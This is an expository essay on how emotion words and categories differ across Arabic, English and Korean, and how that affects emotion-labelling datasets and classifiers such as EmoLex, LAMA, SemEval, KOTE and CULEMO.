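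However, a shared word is indirect evidence. English speakers can say that milk smells funny without being amused, and Austronesian speakers whose word for love can also mean pity don't necessarily pity everyone they love. Comparisons between language families also can't show how closely *huzn* matches "sadness" for readers in Cairo.

### *Tarab* and *hasham*

Studies of Arab music and Bedouin life describe feelings that have no single English word. The descriptions are detailed enough to show how an annotator would classify these feelings using a standard list of emotions.

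In *Making Music in the Arab World*, Racy (2003) uses *tarab* for both the urban music of the eastern Arab world, especially an older repertoire from before the First World War, and the extraordinary emotional state it produces in listeners. The standard word for a singer of this music, *mutrib*, means someone who provides *tarab*. Racy translates *tarab* as "ecstasy", but stretches the English word to cover pain, yearning and a loss of the sense of time as well as delight. Other writers have tried "enchantment" and "aesthetic emotion". *Rhythmic-Temporal Disruptions and the Feeling of Ṭarab* also describes the word as hard to translate directly, but compares the state with Turkish *keyif*, so the feeling may exist well beyond Arabic-speaking cultures.

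Outsiders have long misread Arab listeners' emotional responses to music. Guillaume Villoteau, who studied music in Egypt with Napoleon's expedition of 1798–1799, watched listeners shout and gesture whenever a religious singer drew out a syllable or repeated a passage. His team found this bizarre and annoying, but he acknowledged that outsiders could hardly understand such responses and that it was pointless to condemn the taste of a whole nation.

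An annotator with Plutchik's eight labels doesn't have that option. After Racy improvised on a reed flute at a small gathering, one woman said the music made her cry. An annotator who saw only her tears would probably choose "sadness", and one who knew the setting might choose "joy". Even a valence scale does badly here, because if half the annotators rate the moment as painful and half as delightful, the average falls in the middle, where a bored listener's rating would also be.

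*Hasham* is even harder to translate because it names conduct as well as a feeling. *Veiled Sentiments* (Abu-Lughod, 1986) describes how the Awlad 'Ali, Bedouins of Egypt's Western Desert with whom Abu-Lughod lived, use the word for both the discomfort a person feels before someone more powerful and the modest conduct that goes with it. They rarely use it for someone who is shy in general. They say that a person is ashamed in front of somebody, and they use "is afraid of" and "respects" almost interchangeably with that phrase. When Abu-Lughod felt dizzy and sick after visiting an unfamiliar household, her hosts explained that she had been *mithashma*, the adjective from the same root.

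Who feels *hasham* before whom depends on rank. A young man shows it before his father and other senior men of his lineage, and a client shows it before his patron. Women show it before most older men, but not before a client, however old he is. A bride new to the community learned the local hierarchy by asking her husband's young kinswomen who showed *hasham* before whom. Signs of *hasham* include veiling, a rigid posture, lowered eyes, and not eating or smoking in front of the superior. Abu-Lughod describes a room of talkative women and noisy children falling silent when a respected man walks in.

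Software with Ekman's six labels might return "fear" for that room, and software with a neutral option might return "neutral". Both answers are defensible, since the people are uneasy and their faces may be still. But "fear" leaves out the respect, and neither label conveys that the Awlad 'Ali regard *hasham* as voluntary and honourable, a dignified way of being the weaker party. Someone who feels no unease still shows *hasham* by acting modestly, so even a perfect reading of her feelings would not establish whether the word applied.

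Abu-Lughod wrote about one Bedouin community, the Awlad 'Ali, in the 1980s. An accountant in Beirut may use related words quite differently, or find the community's customs nearly as foreign as an American reader would.

### How English has changed Arabic emotion words

Developers generally write Arabic label lists in Modern Standard Arabic, the written and formal language that Arabs learn at school. Its emotion vocabulary developed in contact with other languages. In *Emotion Terms in Arabic*, Ech-Charfi and Elasri (2025) took 213 English emotion nouns from an American psychological study and looked them up in two English–Arabic dictionaries, Francis Steingass's from 1882 and Mounir and Ramzi Baalbaki's from 1975, revised in 2008. They then traced some of the translations in *Lisan al-'Arab*, a fourteenth-century dictionary based mostly on texts from before the ninth century.

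Steingass had no translation for about 20 of the 213 nouns, among them "nostalgia", "euphoria" and "optimism". The Baalbakis translated all but "practicality", often by using phrases, which they gave for 65 English words compared with Steingass's 17. The two dictionaries shared at least one translation for only 73 nouns, about a third. Both also used the same Arabic word for many English ones. Steingass gave *khawf* for fear, panic, dread, alarm and five other nouns, and the Baalbakis gave *ka'abah* for eleven, including depression, sadness and gloom.

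The word "guilt" shows how translation can introduce an emotion category. In Classical Arabic, *dhanb* meant a wrongdoing, not the feeling that follows it. The Baalbakis translate "guilt" as *shu'ur bi al-dhanb*, "a feeling of guilt", a phrase that does not appear in Steingass or in dictionaries of Classical Arabic. Ech-Charfi and Elasri found it 250 times in a large collection of modern Arabic texts and conclude that writers modelled it on the English.

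The idea of emotion as a separate domain seems to have arrived in a similar way. The two dictionaries each give three words for "emotion", and no word appears in both. Two words now in common use had other meanings: *'atifah* once referred to kinship, and *masha'ir* to the five senses.

Ech-Charfi and Elasri think that the classical meanings of *ghadab*, *khawf* and *huzn* were already close to the basic emotions of anger, fear and sadness. This seems to conflict with Russell and Kayyal's result, in which anger and sadness failed, but the two studies measured different things. Two words can have nearly the same definition while speakers differ in how readily they apply them to a particular face.

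Other basic emotions have weaker matches:

- **Surprise.** Both dictionaries give *mufaja'ah*, which refers to an unexpected event and not to the feeling it causes. A newer verb, *tafaja'a*, does describe being surprised, but the noun has not followed it.
- **Disgust.** Both dictionaries give *qaraf*, which is common in some Middle Eastern countries. North Africans more often say *ishmi'zaz*.
- **Contempt.** The dictionaries have no translation in common, and Steingass gives *qaraf* for this as well as for disgust.
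- **Happiness.** Both dictionaries give *sa'adah*, a word that once meant an easy and fortunate life. Sufi writers used it for inner serenity long before modern contact with English.

The one success in Russell and Kayyal's study was for *farah*, so a developer who follows the dictionaries and labels happy posts *sa'adah* can't rely on that result. The word for surprise, *mufaja'ah*, could affect scores directly. If a boy in a story learns without warning that his grandfather has died, an Arabic-speaking annotator might reasonably choose *mufaja'ah* because the news is unexpected, while an English-speaking annotator chooses "sadness" because of how the boy feels.

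Dictionaries are imperfect evidence of how people speak. Steingass wrote partly for travellers and favoured the spoken Arabic of Egypt and Syria, whereas the Baalbakis wrote for educated Arabs, so some of their disagreement comes from their different purposes. Almost any bilingual dictionary also offers several translations for a word, and Ech-Charfi and Elasri did not compare a pair of European languages to see how much variation is normal. Some translations exist only in dictionaries. One of the Baalbakis' two phrases for "self-control" occurs 1,208 times in the text collection, while the other does not occur at all.

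The history of the Arabic phrase for "guilt" weakens a common kind of argument for universal emotions. If writers built the phrase to match the English word, any close agreement between Arabic and English speakers about which stories involve guilt would be weaker evidence that guilt is universal, because some of the agreement would come from the translators. Ech-Charfi and Elasri believe that modern Arabic emotion words are closer in meaning to their English equivalents than to the classical Arabic words they come from.

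That convergence should help software, at least with educated readers of formal Arabic, because translated labels will suit them better than they would have suited readers in Steingass's time. It should help less with people who express their feelings mainly in a dialect. The convergence also means that a good score in formal Arabic may partly reflect English influence on the language.

### The lexical fallacy

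Ech-Charfi and Elasri leave open whether new words have changed what Arabic speakers feel. The anthropologist Alan Page Fiske would warn against assuming they have. In *The Lexical Fallacy in Emotion Research* (2019), he argues that researchers keep mistaking everyday words for psychological facts. In his view, an emotion exists whether or not a language has a name for it. If people had only the emotions they could name, babies would have none, and English speakers would acquire a new emotion whenever someone coined a word for one.

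Fiske's main example is a feeling he and his colleagues call *kama muta*, a Sanskrit phrase they chose to avoid confusion with ordinary words. They define it as the brief, pleasant emotion people feel when a bond of love or belonging suddenly grows stronger, as at a reunion or a wedding. It often comes with tears, goosebumps or warmth in the chest. English speakers may say that they are moved or touched, but unlike Hungarian, Estonian and Finnish speakers, they have no word for the feeling when a kitten causes it. Viewers whose languages lack such a word still show the other features of the emotion together when they watch cute animals.

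Arabic has a similar gap. According to Fiske, it has several prominent words for *kama muta* in Sufi worship and in music with Sufi roots, but the dialect speakers his group interviewed apparently had none for the same feeling at a Pixar film. Presumably the film still moves them. Likewise, English speakers may feel *tarab* and medieval Arabs may have felt guilt, even though English has no word for the first and classical Arabic had none for the second.

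A word can also cover more than one emotion. In a study of 12 nations, Fiske and his colleagues showed people one video chosen to evoke *kama muta* and another of astonishing feats. Ratings of "awe" and its translations were almost the same for both videos (2.75 and 2.67 on a scale from 0 to 6), although participants' other responses showed that the videos had produced different emotions.

The strength of Fiske's argument depends partly on whether emotions can be identified without words. Constructionists hold that someone who has never learned the concept of *kama muta* may feel a pleasant rush but not that particular emotion. Fiske instead looks for a cause, bodily signs and a motive that regularly occur together, and his group has done this in experiments with more than 10,000 participants in 19 nations. But he admits that he cannot yet say how many of these features must be present, and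 that he often experiences *kama muta* with none of the typical bodily signs. Much of the evidence also consists of people's ratings of their own feelings, which they have to give in words.

The argument refutes any claim that Arabs and Americans must feel differently because their vocabularies differ, but it does not justify English label sets. Fiske found that all but three of 255 emotion terms in ten influential psychological sources were ordinary English words. He asks why a science of emotion should start from "anger" and not from *liget*, its nearest equivalent among the Ilongot of the Philippines, which also covers the energy needed for hard work. If no language's words match the emotions exactly, then neither "anger" nor *ghadab* is the true name of an emotion, with the other only its translation.

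Even if everyone has the same emotions, differences in what emotion words cover matter for software, because its output is a word. Suppose, as an invented example, that Arabic readers would apply *ghadab* to 20 of 100 posts, and that English speakers who understood the posts perfectly would apply "anger" to those 20 and 10 more. A model that used "anger" exactly as English speakers do, and then translated its answers as *ghadab*, would have 100% recall but only 67% precision. A developer might wrongly blame the model's understanding of Arabic. If English speakers had supplied the reference labels, as can happen when a dataset is built from translations, precision would be 100% and the results would not show the mismatch.

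Fine-tuning on posts that Arabic readers had labelled in Arabic could teach the model which feelings *ghadab* covers and which it does not. Back-translation could not do this, and Fiske thinks it helps only modestly. He proposes defining an emotion by its features, which could be adapted for annotators by giving them a short description of each label along with the word. The description of *mufaja'ah* would need only a line to explain that the label means a feeling and not an event. *Hasham* would need a longer one, because the annotator would also have to know who else was present and how they ranked.

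## Label sets for Arabic posts, and a Korean alternative

Few developers define their labels as carefully as Fiske would like. The makers of the best-known Arabic datasets took a list of emotions from American psychology and had Arabic speakers apply it. *On the Use of Emojis to Train Emotion Classifiers* (2019) describes an early case in which two researchers labelled 1,776 tweets about the 2011 Egyptian revolution with Ekman's six emotions. Plutchik's eight emotions came into use for Arabic through a translated dictionary, a collection of tweets and an international competition.

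### An English lexicon in Arabic

An emotion lexicon is a list of words, each marked with the emotions people associate with it. A program can use one without any training by counting the "joy" words and "fear" words in a post. In *Crowdsourcing a Word–Emotion Association Lexicon*, Mohammad and Turney (2013) describe how they built a large English one, usually called EmoLex. They thought labelling words with hundreds of emotions would be expensive and hard on the annotators, so they used Plutchik's eight. They preferred these to Ekman's six partly because most of Ekman's are negative, but did not claim that Plutchik's were more fundamental than anyone else's.

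Mohammad and Turney recruited annotators on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid four cents a word. They wanted five people to judge each of 10,170 entries. Each annotator first had to pick the closest synonym from four words, which exposed people who were guessing or didn't know the word. The annotator then rated how strongly the word was associated with each emotion. The instructions gave examples ("happy" and "fun" for joy) instead of definitions. After the researchers threw out unreliable answers, 8,883 entries remained, with answers from about 2,216 people. The total cost was about $2,100.

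Agreement was modest even in English. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, averaged 0.29. It was highest for anger and sadness (0.39) and lowest for trust (0.24), surprise (0.18) and anticipation (0.14). Trust and anticipation are the two emotions on Plutchik's list that are not on Ekman's, so they were already among the labels annotators agreed on least before translation.

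The low kappa for surprise is partly a result of how kappa is calculated. At least four of the five annotators agreed on 89% of the words, more than for any other emotion. But only 6% of the words were associated with surprise, and people who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time by chance, which kappa discounts. Mohammad and Turney point out that kappa may understate real agreement when one answer is this common.

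The Arabic version of the lexicon came from Google Translate. *NRC Word-Emotion Association Lexicon (aka EmoLex)* lists Arabic among more than twenty languages available in July 2015. The lexicon's later web page, Mohammad and Turney's *NRC Emotion Lexicon* (2011), offers translations into 108 languages, last updated in August 2022. The lexicon's creators justify using translations by citing research showing that most emotional associations are stable across languages. They also warn that some entries may be wrong or may just be English words respelled in another script.

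For *Sentiment Lexicons for Arabic Social Media*, Mohammad, Salameh and Kiritchenko had a native Arabic speaker fluent in English check 300 of the 14,182 Arabic entries. The annotator judged whether each translation kept the English word's positive, negative or neutral sentiment, and found that 35 (11.7%) did not. Positive words failed most often (15%) and negative words least often (8%). The annotator attributed about 23% of the errors to cultural differences, or less than 3% of the words checked. Most of the other errors were Arabic words that were only related to the English word or had a different main sense.

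This result is fairly reassuring about valence, but the check did not cover the eight emotions. A translation whose meaning had shifted from anger to disgust would have passed, because both are negative. Valence is also easier to match than specific emotions, since Arabic and English speakers apply even the standard translations of "anger" and "sadness" differently.

The translated list still helped, though less than a list drawn from Arabic posts. When Mohammad and colleagues added the translated list to a program that classified Arabic posts as positive, negative or neutral, accuracy rose from 62.0% to 63.5%. Adding instead a list they had generated from Arabic tweets, starting with dialect words, raised accuracy to 65.3%, and adding both raised it to 66.6%.

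### Tweets that contain "I am happy"

A lexicon labels individual words without context. *Enabling Deep Learning of Emotion With First-Person Seed Expressions* (Alhuzali, Abdul-Mageed and Ungar, 2018) introduces LAMA, a dataset of whole Arabic tweets. An earlier dataset of 2,984 tweets used Ekman's six emotions, and LAMA extends its method to Plutchik's eight.

The researchers began with 48 seed phrases in formal Arabic and in dialect, each made up of the word for "I" and an emotion word, as in "I am happy". Two native speakers had to agree completely on every phrase. The researchers then collected 1,000 tweets for each emotion, and 7,268 remained after they removed duplicates. Four native speakers with graduate education labelled two emotions each, and a fifth judge labelled 100 tweets per emotion a second time.

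The judges saw each tweet with its seed phrase and decided whether it expressed the one emotion associated with that phrase, rather than choosing from the eight labels. They would accept "I'm so happy I visited mom yesterday" as joy. They might reject a tweet reporting that a man always told journalists he was glad, although it contains a similar phrase. They also rated the emotion in each accepted tweet as low, medium or high.

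| Emotion | EmoLex, English words (Fleiss's kappa) | LAMA, Arabic tweets (Cohen's kappa) | LAMA tweets that both judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.39 | 0.53 | 57% |
| Anticipation | 0.14 | 1.00 | 99% |
| Disgust | 0.31 | 0.49 | 97% |
| Fear | 0.32 | 1.00 | 97% |
| Joy | 0.36 | 0.93 | 92% |
| Sadness | 0.39 | 0.91 | 86% |
| Surprise | 0.18 | 0.77 | 68% |
| Trust | 0.24 | 1.00 | 93% |

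Anticipation and trust are among the weakest labels in the English lexicon but have perfect agreement in LAMA. The lexicon's annotators had to decide for themselves whether a word without context was related to anticipation, while LAMA's judges only had to confirm the emotion that the tweet's writer had already stated. The higher agreement therefore doesn't show that these categories suit Arabic better than English. A LAMA judge who thought a tweet expressed longing rather than anticipation could reject it but could not record why.

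The kappas also depend on very few tweets. Both judges accepted 99 of the 100 anticipation tweets, and kappa is perfect because they both rejected the remaining one. Disgust has the lowest kappa, yet both judges accepted 97 of its tweets. The published figures fit a case in which they both rejected one tweet and disagreed about two. Observed agreement would then be 0.98, chance agreement 0.961, and kappa (0.98 − 0.961) ÷ (1 − 0.961) = 0.49. Anger has a similar kappa, but the judges must have disagreed about roughly 20 anger tweets in 100, far more than for disgust.

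The judges' instructions may explain part of the trouble with anger. Judges had to reject any tweet that expressed more than one emotion, and people who write that they are angry are often hurt or disappointed as well. The finished dataset has 988 tweets labelled "no-emotion". If these are the tweets that the judges rejected, some of them may express several emotions.

The larger limitation is how Alhuzali and colleagues found the tweets. They searched for 48 "I am" phrases, which finds only people who name their own feeling with a word the researchers had already assigned to one of the eight emotions. Someone who feels *hasham* in front of a senior relative is unlikely to announce it on Twitter, and the search would have missed the tweet anyway unless it contained one of those phrases. LAMA therefore shows that Arabic speakers write about Plutchik's eight emotions, but it can't show what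 else they write about.

Before training their models, Alhuzali and colleagues deleted the seed phrases so that the software had to learn from the rest of each tweet. Their best model, a type of neural network that language models have since replaced, reached an F1 score of 70%. They also used Google Translate to turn 756,663 labelled English tweets into Arabic training data, but the results were so poor that the researchers suggested emotion may be lost in translation. But in later research cited by Asseri and colleagues, Arabic models trained on translated English data were up to 90.9% as effective as models trained on Arabic data.

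### Eleven labels, and more than one at a time

SemEval is a series of competitions in which teams test language software on shared data. The first task of 2018 included tweets in English, Spanish and Arabic. Zhang, Mao and Cambria's *Multilingual Emotion Recognition* lists the task's eleven labels. Eight are Plutchik's basic emotions (anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust), and the other three are optimism, pessimism and love, which is one of Plutchik's blends. A separate part of the task covered the strength of anger, fear, joy and sadness. The organisers found the 4,037 Arabic tweets in its training and development data by searching for emotion-related words.

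The 2018 rules also allowed a tweet to have one label, several or none, and this change mattered more than the three extra labels. *Sentiment Analysis* describes an earlier program that sorted tweets along Plutchik's four opposed pairs, so it could record joy or sadness but not both. That would not have worked for the woman whom a reed flute moved to tears. Under the 2018 rules an annotator could have given her both labels, although the combination would still not be *tarab*.

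Surprise and trust are weak here too. *Detecting Emotions in English and Arabic Tweets* puts them at the bottom of its scale for both languages and suggests that few words convey them other than "surprise" and "trust" themselves. It adds that people seldom share these emotions on social media. Both explanations also apply to English and have little to do with Arab culture. Trust may pose a further problem in Arabic because, according to Asseri and colleagues, the Arabic word covers reassurance and confidence in a relationship as well as what Plutchik meant.

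### What translation does to sentiment

A company can also avoid Arabic labels by translating posts into English and running English software on them. Salameh, Mohammad and Kiritchenko (2015), in *Sentiment after Translation*, measured how much sentiment this loses. They used about 1,200 posts in Levantine Arabic, the dialect group of Syria and its neighbours, that already had human translations, and made a second set of translations by machine. At least ten annotators judged each version of each post as positive, negative or neutral, with Arabic speakers judging the originals and English speakers the translations.

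| Version of the posts | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic original | 41.5% | 47.9% | 10.6% |
| Human translation | 35.0% | 43.3% | 21.8% |
| Machine translation | 36.2% | 36.5% | 27.3% |

The neutral share doubled in human translation and grew even more in machine translation. Of the posts that were positive or negative in Arabic, at least one in eight became neutral when a person translated them, and nearly one in five when a machine did. Both figures are lower limits, because some neutral posts may have become positive or negative, offsetting part of the change. In a second set of 2,000 tweets from Syria, machine translation raised the neutral share from 10.1% to 19.6%.

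The effect of translation looks smaller when compared with how often readers disagree anyway. Judgements of the human translations matched those of the Arabic originals for 71% of the posts. When annotators judged the originals, on average only 74% of them chose the most popular answer for a post. Salameh and colleagues conclude that translation affects sentiment, but not dramatically. With machine translation, the match fell to 57%.

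English software matched the Arabic judgements on 62% of the machine translations, more than English speakers did. This seems to be because the translation system's mistakes were consistent. For example, it regularly translated an Arabic prayer for God to grant someone victory as "God forsake". English readers took this as negative, but the software had trained on translated posts with their original Arabic labels and had learned to associate the phrase with positive posts. Anyone who checked the software's correct answer against the translation would have thought it was wrong.

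In a follow-up called *How Translation Alters Sentiment*, Mohammad, Salameh and Kiritchenko asked a bilingual judge why the labels had changed. For 100 human translations whose sentiment no longer matched the original, the judge blamed cultural differences in 73 cases and bad translation in 41, with both causes in some cases. For 100 machine translations of posts from the same collection, the judge blamed cultural differences in 10 cases and bad translation in 95.

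One example of a cultural difference is a post that asks God to have mercy on our dead and cure our sick. All the Arabic annotators called it positive because it is a supplication. Most English speakers called it negative because they read it as a list of the dead and the sick. Another writer mentions not having seen the crescent moon from home. English speakers found this neutral, but Arabic speakers heard disappointment, because sighting the crescent marks the start of a month or a holiday in Islam. Mistranslation is a separate problem. One post complains that most relatives are scorpions, but the machine translation used the wrong sense of an ambiguous word and produced something about a clock.

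The 73% figure is easy to overrate because it comes from a single judge and a selected set of posts. Mohammad and colleagues kept only posts whose Arabic sentiment English software had predicted correctly, then took the 100 on which Arabic annotators agreed most. This selection favoured posts that are clear to Arabic readers, so the proportion among all mismatches could be quite different.

The machine translation came from a generation of systems no longer in use, and a current system would be much less likely to confuse scorpions with clocks. The prayer is a harder problem because English readers misjudged it even though the translation was adequate. A language model that reads the Arabic directly may well recognise it as a supplication, but a company that has English speakers label translated posts will record the wrong reference label however good the translation is.

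### Native speakers and a shared list

Later datasets addressed some of these problems. Asseri and colleagues describe ArPanEmo, a set of 11,128 Arabic posts labelled by hand with ten emotions. It is larger than LAMA and has two more categories. But a longer list of English categories may have the same gaps as a shorter one, so whether the extra two help depends on where they come from.

*SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on over 100,000 short texts in more than 30 languages, including Algerian and Moroccan Arabic. Most of the texts come from a collection called BRIGHTER. Fluent speakers labelled the texts with the emotions on Ekman's list (anger, sadness, fear, disgust, joy and surprise), or with neutral if they found no emotion.

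Muhammad and colleagues changed how answers become reference labels. Annotators could select several emotions and rate each from 0 (absent) to 3 (high intensity). An emotion counted as present if at least two annotators selected it and the average rating was above 0.5. For example, if two of five annotators rated anger 1 and 2 and the other three saw none, the average would be 0.6 and the text would receive the anger label, which a majority vote would have rejected. If both had rated it 1, the average would be 0.4 and the text would not receive the label. The rule should suit texts whose meaning depends on a custom that only some annotators know.

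The two Arabic datasets are small, with 2,687 texts in the Moroccan one and 1,903 in the Algerian one. The Algerian texts come from *La Grande Maison*, a novel by the Algerian writer Mohammed Dib, which a bilingual native speaker translated from French into Algerian Arabic. This is slightly awkward, because Muhammad and colleagues criticise other multilingual datasets for relying on translation. A careful translation of an Algerian novel by an Algerian speaker is very different from English tweets run through Google Translate, but its sentences are still literary narration and dialogue, and few people write like that online.

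| Dataset | Texts for training | Best macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Algerian Arabic | 901 | 0.669 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1,608 | 0.629 |
| English | 2,768 | 0.823 |
| Latin American Spanish | 1,996 | 0.849 |
| Hindi | 2,556 | 0.926 |

The Arabic scores are well below the English one, but the table doesn't support attributing this to Western categories, because the same labels worked better in Hindi than in English. The Hindi texts were probably easy, because annotators made up most of them to express an emotion on a given topic, which was not the purpose of Dib's novel. Differences in training data may also matter. The winning team for both Arabic dialects combined several language models from 2024, so the scores are out of date as a measure of what current software can do.

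Zhang and colleagues kept the standard labels and tried to correct the model. They suspected that multilingual language models treat emotion words in every language as if they had their English meanings. To measure this error, they aligned English with another language using concrete words, such as names of animals and tools, which should mean the same everywhere. They then measured how far each abstract word in the second language lay from its English translation and fed this distance into the model. Macro F1 rose by an average of 0.87 points in Spanish, 1.27 in Japanese and 1.16 in Chinese. The gains were larger in the two Asian languages, as one would expect if distance from English were the problem, but all three were small, and the experiment did not include Arabic.

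### Forty-three Korean emotions

Researchers at Seoul National University changed the list itself. Many Korean developers were using a machine translation of GoEmotions, an English dataset with 27 emotions, and a Korean model trained on it had hundreds of thousands of downloads a month. Jeon, Lee and Kim (2022), in *User Guide for KOTE*, argued that Korean comments needed categories from Korean. They derived theirs from the language's emotion words:

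1. They combined three existing lists of Korean emotion words, removed expressions that were usually not about emotion, and added some that were missing. This left 3,017.
2. They looked up each word in a model that represents words as lists of numbers (vectors), computed from the contexts in which the words occur. Words that people use in similar contexts have similar vectors. The model had vectors for 1,787 of the words.
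3. They had software sort these words into groups of similar vectors, and repeated this with 21,600 different settings, because the number of groups depends on the settings.
4. They merged the results into a single division with 136 groups, read through the groups, dropped those that made no sense and named the rest. They ended up with 43 emotions.

The procedure depended partly on the researchers' judgment. The most likely number of groups was 30, which agreed with many earlier studies. Jeon and colleagues thought 30 was too few for something as complicated as emotion, so they took the next most likely number, 136. They also had to separate opposites by hand, because words for joy and sadness are used in similar sentences and could end up in one group. Another team with the same vectors might have stopped at 30 groups, or kept some that this team discarded.

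Even so, the list contains things that no American psychologist would have put there. Several labels have no close English match:

| Label, as the authors give it in English | Some of the words in the group |
|---|---|
| Preposterous | dumbfounded, stunned, "WTF" |
| Gessepany | failure, miserably, extorted |
| Pathetic | belittled, stupid, impudence |
| Reluctant | unwilling, pressure, cannot be bothered |
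| Attracted | handsome, cute, *aegyo* (a deliberately cute manner) |

Jeon and colleagues left "gessepany" untranslated. Of Plutchik's eight emotions, trust has no label of its own in their set, and the word "trust" appears in a group called "relief", next to "intimate" and "close". Similarly, Asseri and colleagues report that the Arabic word for trust also includes reassurance. Evidence from two unrelated languages is limited, but it suggests that Plutchik's trust may be an odd category for online posts.

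More than 3,000 native speakers then labelled 50,000 online comments from 12 platforms. Five people labelled each comment, and each could choose up to ten labels. For a comment teasing a cat for making a fuss about a bath, four of the five chose "preposterous". One of these four also chose "happiness", and another "irritation". If they had been limited to Plutchik's list, one might have answered "joy" and the other "anger", and the developers would have seen a disagreement even though the two understood the comment in much the same way.

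### The price of a local list

More labels give annotators more ways to differ. Jeon and colleagues report that 99% of the comments had at least one label that two or more people chose, and they conclude that reaching a consensus was not difficult. But if five people each picked three of the 43 labels at random, at least two of them would share a label on about 91% of the comments. The stricter figures are more convincing, since at least three annotators shared a label on 86% of the comments, against about one in eight by chance, though all five did on only 24%. Other workers had also reviewed the labels and could send them back for revision, which would raise agreement. Without a kappa, nobody can compare KOTE exactly with EmoLex or LAMA.

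Rare labels are a second drawback. A model fine-tuned on KOTE had an F1 score of 0.83 for dissatisfaction, which is common in Korean comments, but 0.30 for fear, 0.08 for shame and 0.00 for guilt. Only 84 test comments had the label "guilt". The model had still learned something about guilt. Given one comment with the label and one without, it assigned the higher guilt score to the right one about 86% of the time. But its guilt scores were too low to pass the threshold of 0.3 that the researchers used for every label. A lower threshold for rare emotions, or more examples of them, might have improved some of these F1 scores.

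The model's F1 score, averaged over all labels, was 0.56, compared with 0.41 for the Korean model trained on translated GoEmotions data. Jeon and colleagues suggest that categories suited to Korean culture helped both the annotators and the model. They also admit that the scores are hard to compare, because the two models use different label lists. The Korean dataset also has new text and new annotators, so the higher score could come from avoiding translation rather than from the 43 categories. To separate these effects, someone would have to label the same Korean comments with both lists.

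A local list also rules out most comparisons between languages. Muhammad and colleagues could run a contest in which teams trained a model on some languages and tested it on another, because all the datasets had the same six emotions. Nobody can do this with "gessepany". A researcher who wants to know whether Koreans and Egyptians express the same feelings online needs some common categories, even crude ones. But a shared label may not mean the same thing in both languages, so a local list gives up less comparability than it seems to.

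### An Arabic list from Arabic words

Asseri and colleagues' review of the main Arabic emotion datasets and lexicons mentions none whose labels came from grouping Arabic emotion words. The translated lexicon, LAMA and the Arabic data of both SemEval competitions all started from Plutchik's or Ekman's categories. An Arabic counterpart to KOTE may still exist, but developers who want one will probably have to build it.

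Researchers choosing labels for Arabic posts could not simply repeat the Korean procedure. Formal Arabic text would be the easiest source of word vectors, but English has shaped its emotion vocabulary, so the groups might resemble English categories for that reason alone. A method that handles single words would also miss the phrase for guilt, *shu'ur bi al-dhanb*, and might put *dhanb* (wrongdoing) among words for crimes. Vectors from dialect posts would avoid some of the English influence, but they could separate the two words for disgust, *qaraf* and *ishmi'zaz*, just because Egyptians and Moroccans discuss different things. *Hasham* might be absorbed into a group for respect, much as "obedience" was in Korean.

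As a first step, the same Arabic speakers could label the same posts twice, first with Plutchik's eight names and then with an Arabic list, even a provisional one. If nearly all the posts under one Arabic label had first been labelled "sadness", the new label would only add detail. If they had been spread across "joy", "sadness" and "trust", the eight names would have split up a category that Arabic readers recognise. Labelling the posts twice would also show how the two lists correspond, so developers who adopted the Arabic list could still compare their results with older datasets.

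## Everyday situations labelled by people in different countries

The competition datasets in Arabic, English and Hindi contain different texts, so a gap between two scores may come from the texts rather than the readers. In two newer tests, people of different cultures labelled the same situations. For *CULEMO*, Belay, Haj Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 400 questions in six countries, including the United Arab Emirates. *Tears or Cheers?* presents CEDAR, a benchmark of 1,566 short situations in seven languages, 400 of them with a picture. Both test whether language models can predict each group's majority answer.

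### Four hundred questions in six countries

Belay and colleagues wanted questions about ordinary events that people in the United States, the Emirates, Germany, Ethiopia, India and Mexico might feel differently about. They wrote some themselves, found others on the web and prompted language models for more. People representing each language also proposed events from their own country. The questions cover topics such as table manners, dress, religion and family, and are written to avoid emotion words. One question is how you would feel if a guest left your home without eating anything.

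The researchers wrote the questions in English, ran them through Google Translate and had native speakers check the translations. At least five native speakers in each country then labelled every question, so the Arabic labels were not copied from English speakers' answers. Most of the labellers worked through Mechanical Turk. They could choose joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral. Under the guidelines, love counted as joy and shame as guilt, but surprise and disgust were not options.

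Emirati annotators settled on "neutral" for 58% of the questions, compared with 50.5% for Americans and 87% for Germans. These figures don't show that Emiratis or Germans are unemotional, because each country's representatives had proposed local customs and most questions therefore describe customs from other countries. An Emirati may have no feelings about a guest who refuses a *gursha*, the Ethiopian gesture of feeding a companion by hand. Other annotators may have chosen "neutral" because they would have been surprised or disgusted but could not say so.

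The German figure is also a reason not to treat the West as one culture. In Naudet's (2026) interview *Do Our Emotions Have a Culture?*, the psychologist Batja Mesquita recalls that when she moved from the Netherlands to the United States, Americans' constant praise embarrassed her because Dutch people are not supposed to be more special than anyone else.

Belay and colleagues compared the majority labels of every pair of countries. Agreement ranged from 29%, between Germany and India, to 55%, which the Emirates reached with both Ethiopia and Germany. The Emirates and Germany agree mostly because both often chose "neutral". If Germans and Emiratis had assigned that label at random at their usual rates, both would have chosen it for 0.87 × 0.58 = 50.5% of the questions. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore at most (0.55 − 0.505) ÷ (1 − 0.505) = 0.09, so the two groups hardly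 agree on which events call for an emotion.

### One answer for every country

Belay and colleagues then gave the questions to 11 language models, all from 2024 or earlier. In one version of the test the prompt began "You live in", followed by the country's name. The published examples include these answers from GPT-4:

| How would you feel if... | Americans | Emiratis | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
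| you did not tip the waiter? | guilt | neutral | guilt for all six countries |
| someone insulted someone's religion? | neutral | anger | anger for all six |
| someone wore black to a wedding? | sadness | neutral | neutral for all six |
| someone joined your meeting ten minutes late? | anger | neutral | neutral for the United States, anger for the other five |

GPT-4's answer to the tipping question looks like a plain cultural error, since the question is short, has no picture to misread, and included the correct answer among its options. GPT-4 seems to have applied a rule that tipping is expected, even after being told it lived in the Emirates. But the rule isn't only American, since Ethiopians, Indians and Mexicans also answered "guilt".

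GPT-4 labelled the insult to religion correctly for Emiratis but incorrectly for Americans. For the late colleague, it swapped the two countries' labels. Across all seven published examples, it matched the Emirati label four times and the American label four times, which doesn't fit the idea that it simply answers as an American would.

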